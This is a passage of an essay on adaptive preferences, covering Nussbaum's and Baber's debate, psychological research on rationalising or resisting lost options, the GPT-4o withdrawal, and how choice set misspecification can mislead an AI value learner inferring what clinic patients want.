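Nussbaum rejects two simple ways of treating preferences like these. Subjective welfarism counts every existing preference equally and bases policy on the total. It implies that the women in Andhra Pradesh did not need clean water as long as they did not ask for it. Platonism, as she uses the word, gives people's wants no role in showing that something is good, so the women's later delight in their cleaner village would be irrelevant. She thinks welfarists are right to respect people's choices, and platonists are right to notice how often power and fear influence those choices.

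One compromise is to correct people's preferences before counting them. The economist John Harsanyi proposed counting a person's "true" preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Nussbaum asks what that state of mind would be. Vasanti was afraid of her husband and of destitution, and Jayamma was used to unequal treatment. If people can choose well only when they are free of fear and believe in their own worth, then Harsanyi's procedure already contains a view about how people ought to live.

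The philosopher Richard Brandt tried to exclude such views. He proposed a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly compares her desires with established facts, free of pressure and evaluative language. The desires that survive are her rational ones. Brandt expected this to remove an aversion to marrying someone of another race, since children acquire that aversion from their culture. Nussbaum replies that children may also need their culture to teach them to care about the poor, so Brandt's treatment would remove too much. Designers who want an AI system to infer what people would want if they were calm and well informed face the same difficulty, because they must decide which influences to remove.

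Nussbaum also discusses the legal theorist Cass Sunstein, who makes a point similar to Elster's. Sunstein argues that laws and institutions help create people's preferences, so we cannot justify them simply by pointing to those preferences.

Nussbaum therefore starts from a list of central capabilities that she thinks a life worthy of human dignity requires and constitutions should guarantee. It includes living to a normal age, bodily integrity, political participation, play and holding property on equal terms with men. She gives a preference less weight because of what it is a preference for, not because habit produced it. If people have got used to wanting something on the list, their preference counts, but if they have got used to not wanting it, their preference does not count against it.

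What people want still influences Nussbaum's list. She gave property rights little attention until she heard how much Indian women cared about having land in their own names. She also observes that women who have learned to read, or have gained clean water or political rights, do not want to go back. She is less sure about living in relation to animals and nature, which she added because Scandinavian participants in the project insisted on it. Some South Asian participants disagreed, and people seem to get used equally to having nature around and to doing without it.

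She sees that this appeal to people's wants could become circular, since any government could point to desires that it had itself created. She replies that some desires, such as those for food, health and security, persist in every culture, and that no argument will persuade a hungry person that he is not hungry. This reply is convincing about hunger but less convincing about property or political rights, where people's wants vary much more with what they have seen.

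### No earlier want to return to

Nussbaum notes that Elster's account requires a person to have given up a desire, whereas Sen's includes people who never had it. A woman may not want schooling because everyone has always told her it is not for girls. Sen's cases are also limited to things central to human life, and Nussbaum thinks Elster's account needs such a limit. Children who would like to fly stop wanting to, and she herself once hoped to be the best opera singer in the world. Such people have adapted to what is possible without planning to, and are probably better off for it. People under feudalism who did not aspire to political equality, by contrast, had stopped hoping for something they had a right to.

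The difference matters to a value learner. The designers of Ana's booking system could look up what she chose before the closure. But if she had a daughter who grew up afterwards and had never seen a doctor, the records would contain no earlier preference for the daughter. The designers could try to estimate the daughter's no-interference baseline, the preferences she would have had if the system had not acted, but they would have to guess from other people's lives. In a village like the one near Mahabubnagar, even a perfect estimate would not help, because the deprivation existed before any AI system. Without the system, the women would still have thought their water was fine.

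Elster's test of restoring the option has to change as well, because Ana's daughter never had the option. The clinic can only offer it to her, let her try it and see whether she would willingly give it up. Nussbaum uses this form of the test. Some women seem to be exceptions, because they go back from paid work to life at home or take up the veil again. Nussbaum answers that they have changed how they use their freedom but have not asked to lose it. For example, Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman who regretted giving up the veil, vehemently opposed a campaign to make it compulsory for women in Pakistan.

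### Did the women ever prefer their condition?

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that the women in these stories were making the best of their condition and never preferred it. Baber distinguishes a desire, a felt yearning, from a preference, a disposition to choose one thing over another given all the relevant information. People can get rid of a yearning and keep the preference. For example, Baber, a dieter, no longer craves cheese and walks past the cheese counter out of habit, but would eat it again if it stopped being fattening.

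On this account, Vasanti's first choice was a home without beatings, her second was a home with occasional beatings, and her third was homelessness, safe from her husband. She had good reason to think the first was impossible, so she took the second. When she learned that her family was willing to take her back, she left, but her ranking had not changed. Jayamma would likewise have gladly taken a better job. Since none was available, she preferred to do a bad job without being constantly outraged about it.

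Baber contrasts these women with the hostages in a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm. Several hostages became attached to their captors, and one, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. Unlike Vasanti, the hostages did not get away when they had the chance. Baber counts this as a real change of preference and thinks such changes are rare.

If Baber is right, we can defend the campaign in Andhra Pradesh without a list of capabilities and without calling anyone's wants deformed, because the women got what they had preferred all along. Baber is also cautious about surveys in which women say that a husband may be justified in beating his wife. In Nigeria, 44 percent of women said so in 2003 and 21 percent in 2013. Baber suspects that many of the women were describing the local rules rather than approving of them, and that people learn to distinguish the two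 as they get more education and contact with the outside world.

Baber is probably right about Vasanti, and Nussbaum need not disagree, since she also says that Vasanti always hated the abuse. The women in Andhra Pradesh are a harder case. By Baber's definition, they already preferred clean water, whatever they thought at the time, if they would have chosen it once they knew what dirty water was doing to them. That may be a good way to define what would benefit them, but we can't learn from it what they would have written on a questionnaire or what a learner would have inferred from watching them.

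Baber also counts knowledge of other moral codes as relevant information, which brings back the problem with Harsanyi's proposal. Nussbaum describes women in Gujarat who gained confidence from videos of other poor women doing new kinds of work. If the videos had taught them to stay indoors all day, she says, we would not think they had discovered their true preferences. We already need some view about what is good for people to call one kind of video information and the other indoctrination.

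Baber calls Nussbaum's account of Jayamma's thoughts highly speculative, and this is fair. But Baber's rankings are also guesses about what the women would have chosen. Neither reports asking the women, while they were still deprived, to compare their lives with a better one they believed they could have.

### When adapting is sensible

Other philosophers accept that people's preferences change, and argue that the change is often good for them. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, defends the kind recommended by the Stoics and Epicureans, in which a person drops a desire because keeping it makes her unhappy in her situation. She may do this deliberately or hardly notice it. She need not deceive herself, because she can stop wanting something without deciding that it is bad. Breakey distinguishes this from resignation, in which people are not content and still want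 the thing, but have learned that nothing they do will help or that their happiness does not matter.

Someone who stops wanting what she cannot get avoids disappointment and worry, and no longer spends time and effort on a hopeless pursuit. Breakey adds that a preference can deserve respect even if it has a bad history. In his example, Amy's parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She now loves the game, and taking it away would harm her. He also discusses Donald Bruckner's test, under which an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it.

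This seems right about how the clinic's staff should treat Ana while the closure lasts. If she has accepted chat, they have no reason to keep reminding her of doctors she cannot see. But it does not follow that the closure was acceptable, because people can wisely adapt to losses that nobody should have imposed on them. Breakey himself advises caution about giving adapted preferences certain roles in politics, even when they are reasonable for the people who hold them. Bruckner's test also works poorly for people who have known only one way of life. Before the campaign, a woman in Andhra Pradesh might have examined her contentment and endorsed it, because she knew no other life to compare hers with.

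Breakey suggests that some losses seem to produce helplessness rather than contentment, and that widespread powerlessness may be one of them. This could help Nussbaum, because if people cannot adapt to being without something, that is some evidence that they need it. But people who do adapt may still need it, as Sen's contented but ill man shows.

### Disability and whose word counts

Many disabled people say that their lives are good, and other people often put this down to adaptation. But if others treat a disabled person's unhappiness as confirmation that disability is bad and her happiness as adaptation, nothing she says can count as evidence against their view. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that dismissing testimony this way assumes that disability is bad for people, which is the point in dispute. A person who has been deaf for forty years also knows much more about being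 deaf than most of those who doubt her.

We can believe a woman who says her life in a wheelchair is good and still think her circumstances are unfair. Sen noted that a wheelchair user needs more resources than other people to get around equally well. Nussbaum thinks he was wrong to treat this as a simple physical difference. Wheelchair racers finish marathons faster than runners do, but the lack of ramps and bus lifts holds wheelchair users back in daily life. The woman may therefore be right about her life even though the town wrongs her by leaving its buses inaccessible.

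This reply works less well when changes to the environment, such as ramps, would not help. If a list of central capabilities includes something a person's body makes impossible, the theory seems to imply that she lacks something important, however good she finds her life. It is safer to accept what disabled people say about their lives unless something other than the disability itself gives reason for doubt, such as evidence that they have never heard of an available treatment. A learner that gave less weight to the contentment of everyone with fewer options than average would systematically discount disabled people's answers.

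### Misdiagnosis and paternalism

The philosopher Serene Khader, whose 2011 book Baber quotes, agrees with Nussbaum that bad circumstances can deform people's wants, and that we have no obligation to fulfil the deformed ones. But she warns aid workers that they can easily see adaptation where there is none. They may blame a woman's psychology for what is really a lack of options, overlook a trade-off she has made, or mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. Khader wants them to work with the women concerned to decide what should change. At the clinic, a patient may use chat because she would lose a day's pay by coming in. Persuading her of the value of doctors wouldn't help her, but an evening appointment might.

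Correctly identifying a preference as adaptive does not settle who has the right to overrule a person's own view of her life. Nussbaum takes this charge of paternalism seriously, and replies that governments should aim to give people capabilities and leave them free not to use them. For example, a state can protect freedom of religion without making anyone religious. Similarly, a clinic can offer in-person appointments to patients who will never book one.

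This is a good answer to the fear that Nussbaum would force people to live in a particular way, but it leaves open who should write the list. Nussbaum consulted women's groups as well as academics and tried to keep intimidation and hierarchy out of the discussions, but excluding them already reflects values on her list. Providing options also costs money. Baber complains that the list gives no guidance on how to divide scarce resources, for example between keeping people in rich countries alive into extreme old age and helping people in poor countries live longer. A clinic that keeps a doctor free for contented chat users may have less to spend on its emergency ward.

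Leaving adapted preferences alone is not neutral either, because a policy based on them favours the status quo, as Nussbaum observes, following Sen. The charge of paternalism is also weaker against a clinic that reopens a service it had closed than against an outsider who comes to a village with a plan to improve it.

### What a learner would have to find out

Suppose that Ana, her daughter and a deaf neighbour all say they prefer chat. Treating their answers alike would be a mistake. Ana has grown to dislike waiting rooms since the closure. Her daughter has never seen a doctor. The neighbour finds typing easier than lip-reading, and preferred chat when she could still book a visit.

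The preferences differ partly in what caused them. The closure explains Ana's and may explain her daughter's, but it does not explain the neighbour's. The clinic also has to consider what each preference is about, because some adaptation is harmless, such as adapting to never becoming an opera singer. Data on which service patients prefer cannot establish that giving up medical examinations is more serious than giving up a favourite seat in the waiting room, so someone has to make that judgement and build it into the system.

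The clinic also has to know which alternatives each woman knew about and thought she could have. Vasanti's decision to stay looked quite different once it was clear that she hadn't expected her family to take her back. This is the easiest of the missing facts to collect, because the clinic can use a questionnaire to ask patients what they believe is available and whether they have ever tried it.

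## What people do when an option is taken away

Ana's booking system can learn from adjusted preferences only if patients adjust when they lose an option. For decades, two bodies of psychological research gave opposite answers about how people respond to such a loss. One found rationalisation, in which people come to judge a restriction, or what it leaves them, more favourably because they have to live with it. The other found reactance, in which people want something more because it is forbidden. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) describes a classic example of reactance from 1966. Participants who learned that they could not have a particular record as a gift, and had to pick another, rated the missing record as much more desirable.

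Either response would mislead a system that surveyed Ana after the closure. She would seem to care less about seeing a doctor than she did before if she had rationalised the closure, and more if she was reacting against it.

### Sour grapes in the laboratory

In *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent (2020) report six experiments with 1,304 people in the United States and Norway. In most of the experiments, participants took a practice round of a cognitive test and then received false feedback. According to the team's Scientific American article, *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, half were told they had scored in the bottom 20 percent and half in the top 20 percent. Participants then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how happy they would feel if they finished in the top 10 percent on the real test.

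People who had received poor feedback expected less happiness from a top score than the other group did. They also claimed that the test had little to do with who they were or how their lives would go. The researchers then gave everyone a top score. Both groups were equally happy, and those with poor feedback were much happier than they had expected. The main exceptions were people with a strong drive to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them.

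People can therefore say they value an option less when they still value it as much as before. Ana might say that seeing a doctor again would make little difference to her, yet be as glad as ever to get an appointment. A value learner that relied on her prediction would record a change in her preferences when only her prediction had changed.

The result has two weaknesses as evidence about Ana. First, people who expected a bad score were pleasantly surprised, which may have made them happier and hidden a real fall in how much they valued success. Second, Sjåstad and colleagues interpret the low predictions as a way of protecting one's pride after a failure, but Ana has not failed at anything. The clinic closed its booking page, so she has less reason to tell herself that doctors never mattered.

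### Certain and uncertain restrictions

Laurin and colleagues suspected that people rationalise restrictions that are certain and resist those they might still escape. They told 76 students that, according to experts, lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some students read nothing more. Others read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

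Compared with students who had read only the experts' view, those for whom a law was certain favoured lower limits more, and those for whom it was only probable favoured them less, although the second difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both effects appeared in students who drove often but not in those who seldom drove.

The students may have thought the law was good because it was certain to pass. To check this, the researchers asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving, and told half of them that the ban would apply in India. Anyone who judged a law by its chances of passing should have done so for either country. But when the ban was certain to pass, using a phone while driving mattered less to the Americans who read about a ban at home than to those who read about one in India. When the ban at home was only likely to pass, using a phone while driving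 mattered more to them, even if officials were very unlikely to reject the ban.

Both experiments were small, with about 25 students per group in the first and 32 people per group in the second. Participants read a short text and gave their opinions straight away. Both restrictions also came with a good safety argument, which people could use if they wanted to feel better about the restrictions.

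In *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) surveyed 288 voters and non-partisans before the American presidential election of 2000, and varied how likely each candidate seemed to win. They also asked 203 students about changes in tuition fees that seemed more or less likely. When people cared about the outcome, they rated even an unwelcome one as more desirable the more likely it seemed. If bans followed the same pattern, people would show some acceptance of a probable ban, but Laurin and colleagues found that they resisted it. The results may differ because a fee increase or an election result does not forbid people to do anything, though this is only a guess.

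### Before and after a ban takes effect

*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) compared people's attitudes shortly before and shortly after three real political changes took effect. People already knew the changes were coming, so the news could not explain a sudden shift.

The first change was a ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that people surveyed on the Tuesday after the ban began were more positive about it than people surveyed on the Tuesday before. Different people answered on the two days, so this comparison is weaker than those that followed.

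Laurin next surveyed 248 smokers in Ontario, where a new law banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. The smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in such places, then answered again either just before or just after the law took effect. The second estimates were much the same as the first among those who answered before, but lower among those who answered after. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, Laurin thinks they had adjusted their memories to make the law less upsetting. They may also have been reluctant to admit to a habit that had just become illegal. Either way, the clinic's old booking records would be a better guide to how often Ana used to see a doctor than asking her.

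The largest of the three studies followed 621 Americans through Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. They gave their views of him in December, again a week before the inauguration, and once more shortly after it. Their attitudes became more positive once he was president, even among people who had wanted another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. The shift appeared whether or not people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him, which is evidence against ordinary learning as the cause. It accompanied a growing sense that his presidency was real, which Laurin thinks prompts people to rationalise.

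Someone can dislike a president slightly less and still prefer his opponent. None of Laurin's studies shows a reversal like Ana's, from preferring the doctor to preferring chat. But a system that went by satisfaction scores could count the closure as an improvement even if people still preferred the doctor.

### Years of poverty or disability

Laurin's surveys covered days or weeks, but Ana might live with the closure for years. Household panels, in which the same people answer the same questions every year, give some idea of how far people get used to serious losses. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, used German data on almost 54,000 people. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor and showed little sign of recovering while they remained poor.

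Studies disagree on how much well-being people recover after becoming disabled. Oswald and Powdthavee estimated from British data that people recovered roughly 30 to 50 percent of the well-being they had lost, depending on how severe the disability was (*Does happiness adapt?*, 2008). Lucas found little recovery on average in German and British panel data (*Long-term disability is associated with lasting changes in subjective well-being*, 2007).

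The findings on poverty suggest that Sen's contented poor man is not typical of people who were once better off. They do not cover people who have always been poor, such as the women Nussbaum met near Mahabubnagar. The panels also measure satisfaction rather than preference, and the two can differ, as they did for Railton's colostomy patients.

### When a choice reveals a preference instead of changing it

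Much older evidence comes from experiments using the free-choice paradigm, which Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate several items, choose between two of them, and rate the items again. They usually rate the item they chose higher than before and the one they rejected lower. Psychologists took this as a sign that people adjust their preferences to reduce the discomfort of having given something up.

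Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that the ratings could move apart in this way even if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose that a participant values one poster at 7 and another at 5, but happens to rate both at 6. When she has to choose, she will probably take the poster she likes better. If her later ratings are more accurate, they will be about 7 and 5. Her choice reflected a difference that her first ratings had missed, but it looks as if choosing created that difference. Simulations in *Choice-induced preference change in the free-choice paradigm* confirm that random error alone can produce the pattern.

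Later experiments avoided the problem. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, describe one in which participants believed they had made choices, but the experimenter had fixed the results in advance. Those "choices" could not reflect what people liked, yet the ratings still moved apart. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled studies without the flaw and concluded that the effect is real. The original experiments probably overestimated it, since they would have measured the real effect and the random error together.

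A value learner can make the same mistake. If the patients who chose chat while the doctor was still available later rate it more highly, the learner may infer that using chat changed their minds, when they may have liked it better all along. To find out how using chat affects people, researchers have to assign it at random.

### Asking for a person and getting an AI

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied emotional support in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, using a survey of 250 people followed by two experiments of about 850 people each. Participants recalled an important emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or another participant. On average, they expected more emotional support from a human, but also more judgement. In the two experiments, 69.6 and 63.2 percent chose the AI.

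The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot or a human listener, regardless of what they had chosen, and told them which one. Each person talked with their listener by text for five minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. It had the same instructions as the human listeners, to be supportive and empathetic. The main analysis covers 944 people who described their own experiences. Of these, 171 had asked for a human but were assigned the chatbot.

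People who asked for the AI and got it reported feeling more empathy, enjoying the conversation more, being more satisfied and being keener to continue than people who talked to a human. People who asked for a human but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than those who talked to a human, but their other ratings were no higher. The researchers had a language model score the chatbot's messages for empathy and found no difference between those sent to people who had wanted the AI and those sent to people who had not, so the chatbot had not treated the second group worse.

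Even so, talking to the AI made people more likely to want one next time. Of those assigned the AI, 70.1 percent said they would choose an AI for their next such experience, compared with 45.5 percent of those assigned a human. Among people who had originally asked for a human, those who got the AI were also significantly more likely to choose an AI for the future than those who got a human.

Most of the gap between these figures comes from a fall in preference for AI among people who talked to a human. By the group sizes that Shi and colleagues report, about 62 percent of that group had originally asked for the AI, and the share preferring AI later fell to 45.5 percent. Among people who talked to the AI, the share hardly changed, from about 68 percent to 70.1 percent. This comparison is rough, because the later question offered "a human stranger" instead of another participant. But it suggests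 that closing in-person booking could affect Ana's preferences in two ways, by giving her more experience of chat and by taking away the visits that might have kept her attached to seeing a doctor.

### Had they adapted or learned something?

Elster's test distinguishes a learned preference from an adapted one by whether it survives when the lost option comes back. The question about the future offered participants a human again, though only hypothetically, and the effect persisted. Their beliefs had also changed as we would expect if they had discovered something. On a seven-point scale, people rated the AI's emotional support about one point higher after talking to it than before. After the conversation, those who had asked for a human rated it as highly as those who had asked for the AI had rated it before theirs. Ratings also rose among people who had wanted the AI, who had no disappointment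 to explain away.

This looks more like learning than sour grapes, but the experiment cannot rule out some rationalisation. After the conversation, participants gave detailed beliefs only about the partner they had talked to, so we cannot tell from those beliefs whether people who were denied a human came to think less of human listeners. They had also lost their preferred option for only five minutes, and they answered immediately afterwards. Shi and colleagues add that some may have strategically asked for the option they didn't want, hoping to be given the other one.

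People also learned little about human listeners in general, because the listeners were strangers from the same online study. People who had asked for a human and got one received less support than they had expected. Someone could reasonably conclude that a chatbot is a better listener than a stranger in a survey, but not that it is better than a friend or Ana's doctor.

Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, to see whether such shifts last. The researchers randomly assigned participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could name both an AI and a human.

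| Type of conversation | Would choose an AI, start → end | Would choose a human, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All 981 participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Participants who used the chatbot daily but kept to non-personal topics hardly changed in how much they wanted to discuss personal issues with an AI, so daily use alone did not create that desire. Participants were also more likely to choose an AI at the end if the chatbot had often validated their feelings. But the researchers did not vary how often it did so, and people who already liked this kind of support may have prompted more of it.

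Participants in this trial lost no options and could talk to their friends as usual, so the trial is evidence about how experience affects preferences, not about how people cope with a loss. The 981 people analysed were also the more committed of the 2,539 who had enrolled, and they reported whom they would choose, not whom they turned to.

The distinction between learning and rationalisation may matter less than it seems for the argument about value learners, though. If the clinic closes in-person booking, patients who would never have tried chat will have to use it, and some will find it better than they expected. The system can then record a real rise in the preference for chat even if no one has rationalised the change.

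### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5, and most users lost access to the older model. Many people were attached to GPT-4o and protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought it back as an option. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and wanted to be able to choose the earlier model again. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

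Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the first removal. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to include a demand for rights or a say in the decision (27.7 against 14.9 percent). The rate was highest, at 51.6 percent, among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed". Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal.

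Lai calls this pattern "reactance-like", and the evidence supports little more than that. A complaint about force is close to a complaint about rights, so some of the association may come from the vocabulary. The posts came from only 381 accounts. More importantly, Lai had no measure of how much these people wanted GPT-4o before they lost it. They may have been just as attached to it in July, when they had no reason to post about it.

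Many protesters said the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this with 2,100 responses from GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini to emotionally difficult conversations, and found no significant difference in empathy between the models. We would expect this result if losing GPT-4o had made it seem better than it was. But people may have missed its tone, or a way of working they had developed with it, and an empathy score would not measure either. The study also tested GPT-5-mini rather than the model that replaced GPT-4o in August.

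The two removals allow a rough test of the idea that certainty brings acceptance. OpenAI could reverse the first and did, so we would expect resistance to it, but the second was final. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement, stayed high for some time and then gradually declined.

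A peak at the moment of final loss does not fit a simple version of the theory. But the protesters had won once and had reason to think they could win again, so the retirement may not have seemed final to them. The later decline could mean that they accepted the retirement, but it could equally mean that they gave up or found another service. Only 2.3 percent of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives, but people who had happily moved on had little reason to keep using the hashtag.

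Those people may have been much more numerous. OpenAI (2026) gave as one reason for the retirement that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The model had stopped being the default more than five months before the announcement. Some users had probably come to prefer its successors, while others may never have looked for the older model in the menu, so the figure does not show how many had adjusted.

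### Which closures people adjust to

People are most likely to rationalise a restriction that affects them, that they cannot escape and that is already in force. *Reversible decisions* (2013) reports that people say they want the chance to change their minds later, but that earlier research found them less satisfied with decisions they could reverse. So the clinic would probably hear more complaints if it called its closure a trial than if it called it permanent, even if patients valued doctors equally in both cases.

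The strength of the original preference also matters. According to the research that Kanwal and Tran review, making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. A patient who sees a doctor once a year for a cough may come to prefer chat more easily than one who has seen the same doctor through a long illness. Laurin and colleagues also doubt that people would rationalise every restriction that is certain. They suggest that some might be too sudden or abhorrent, such as a government announcement that the state will arrange all marriages from now on.

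Adjustment should also be easier if the remaining option is good. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the chatbot gave people better support than they had expected. Poor people have no such substitute, which may be partly why their satisfaction stays low. When the AI companion service Soulmate shut down, according to a study by Jaime Banks that Lai cites, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services and others mourned them as if they had died. Users who succeeded in recreating their companions had replaced what they lost, but they had not stopped wanting it.

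Whoever closes an option controls several of these conditions, including how final the closure seems and when to ask people about it. If the clinic surveys Ana while it is still debating whether to end in-person booking, reactance may lead her to overstate how much she wants to see a doctor. She may understate it if the clinic waits until the option has gone for good.

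## Misreading choices made from a shorter list of options

Suppose that Ana neither rationalises the closure nor reacts against it. She wants to see a doctor exactly as much as she did before, and she books chats because she needs care and the clinic offers nothing else. The booking system may still assign a probability close to 1 to her preferring chat, even if its only error is treating doctor's appointments as still available to her.

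### From a choice to a belief

In its full form, the Boltzmann rule gives the probability that a person whose reward function has the parameter θ will choose c from the option set C:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c according to θ, β again sets how reliably she picks the best option, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The learner observes c and wants to know θ, so it applies Bayes' rule:

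P(θ | c, C) ∝ P(c | θ, C) · P(θ)

P(θ) is the probability the learner gave to θ before seeing the choice. A choice supports whichever hypothesis made it more likely. Because the sum depends on C, the same choice can be strong evidence when made from one list of options and no evidence when made from another.

In this example, β = 1 and two hypotheses about Ana each have a probability of one half. Hypothesis A is that an in-person visit is worth 2 to her and a chat is worth 0, and hypothesis B is the reverse. Ana then uses chat three times.

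If both services were open, Ana's probability of choosing chat each time was 1 / (e^2 + 1), or about 0.12, under A and e^2 / (e^2 + 1), or about 0.88, under B. Each chat is therefore e^2 (about 7.4) times as likely under B, and three chats give odds of e^6 in favor of B. If only chat was open, the sum in the denominator has a single term, which equals the numerator, so Ana was certain to choose chat under either hypothesis.

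| What the learner thinks was open | Probability of each chat under A | Probability of each chat under B | Odds for B after three chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-person visits and chat | 0.12 | 0.88 | about 403 to 1 |
| Chat only | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

Assuming that people choose less reliably only delays the mistake. After n chats the odds are e^(2βn), so the learner needs thirty chats with β = 0.1 to reach the same odds as after three chats with β = 1.

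A learner with the right list avoids a false conclusion, but it stays at one half and learns nothing about how much Ana wants to see a doctor. That uncertainty still affects what the system should do next. Suppose that if both services were open, Ana would use the one she liked better, and that this would be worth 2 to her under either hypothesis. For a learner at one half, the expected value to her of a clinic with only chat is 1, so the expected gain from reopening in-person booking is also 1. For the learner that has reached 403 to 1, the expected gain is about 0.005, and almost any cost of reopening would outweigh it.

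### Choice set misspecification

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) named this kind of mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared both packs concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The correct list therefore contains only the options a person noticed and could have chosen, which may be fewer than those on the shelf.

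Freedman and colleagues classify these mistakes by comparing the learner's list with the person's real one. In each class name, A means that the best option on either list was open to the person, and B means that it was only on the learner's list. The number shows how the lists overlap. They measure regret as how much worse a robot performs with the wrong list than with the right one, so negative regret means that the wrong list happened to help.

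| Class | The learner's list | Best option open to the person? | Typical effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | leaves out real options | yes | too sure | 0.04 |
| A2 | adds unavailable options | yes | not sure enough | −0.04 |
| A3 | does both | yes | too sure | −0.001 |
| B2 | adds unavailable options | no | not sure enough | 0.228 |
| B3 | does both | no | no clear tendency | 2.059 |

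These figures come from simulations on four grids of 20 by 20 squares, some of which contain lava. A robot starts in the top left corner and has 35 steps to reach a goal in the bottom right. The robot is given the value of reaching the goal, but has to infer how the person values avoiding lava and each extra step. A simulated person demonstrates the best path on their list. The robot then makes its inference twice, once using the person's real list and once using a wrong one. Freedman and colleagues generated six random pairs of lists for each class on each grid.

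The median regret was zero in every class, because the wrong list often left the robot's eventual path unchanged. But some regrets were far above the averages, including 24.7 in the worst B3 case. In that class, the path the person demonstrates can be the worst on the robot's list. If it is the longest path and crosses the most lava, the robot infers that the person prefers longer paths and more lava.

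A fifth grid shows how an ordinary human habit could cause such a mistake. The simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, since people tend to think of a goal as the place to stop. The robot's list had one additional path, which avoided the lava altogether but did not end at the goal. The person demonstrated a long route with some lava, and the robot drew badly wrong conclusions about what they valued, with a regret of 0.666.

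### Why the clinic's learner is too sure

For a patient who prefers the doctor, the clinic is a B2 case, because the learner's list includes a better option that was not open to her. But the B2 robots tended to be underconfident, while the clinic's learner is far too confident. Freedman and colleagues do not explain the B2 result, but it is probably explained by the number of options that were actually open.

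Suppose the clinic also offers phone calls with a nurse, and after the closure Ana picks a call over a chat. The learner is estimating whether she likes human contact. If she does, a visit is worth 2 to her, a call 1 and a chat 0. If she would rather avoid people, the order is reversed. When the learner correctly lists only the call and the chat as her options, her choice raises the probability that she likes contact from 0.5 to 0.73. If it wrongly adds the visit to the list, she seems to have turned down both the option with the most contact and the option with the least. These two pieces of evidence cancel exactly, so the probability stays at 0.5.

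An option that the learner wrongly thinks was available can thus make a real comparison less informative. Freedman and colleagues drew their lists at random from a larger stock of paths, so most of the lists probably contained several paths. When chat is the only real option, the person's choice involves no comparison. The learner should then give each of its two hypotheses a probability of one half. That is the most uncertain it can be, so any error makes it overconfident.

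Having only one real option also removes a safeguard. Freedman and colleagues point out that a B2 learner's list includes everything on the person's list, so if the person had at least two options, the learner's list contains something worse that they turned down. Ana's only real option was chat, so she turned nothing down. If she prefers the doctor, chat is the worst option on the learner's list, and the learner updates directly away from the truth, as in the worst B3 cases.

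The same mistake belongs to class A2 for Ana's deaf neighbour, who really does prefer chat. The learner becomes confident of something true, but on evidence that does not support it. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers who are unsure should lean towards a longer list, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. That may be sensible for a robot that might overlook something people can do. It is bad advice for a clinic that has just removed a service, because there the longer list is the mistake. Whether that mistake does harm depends on the preference the learner is trying to discover.

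The mistake is also hard to notice, because when a learner's model includes a closed option, every choice people make is still possible under the model. The opposite error, leaving out a real option, shows up as soon as someone picks that option.

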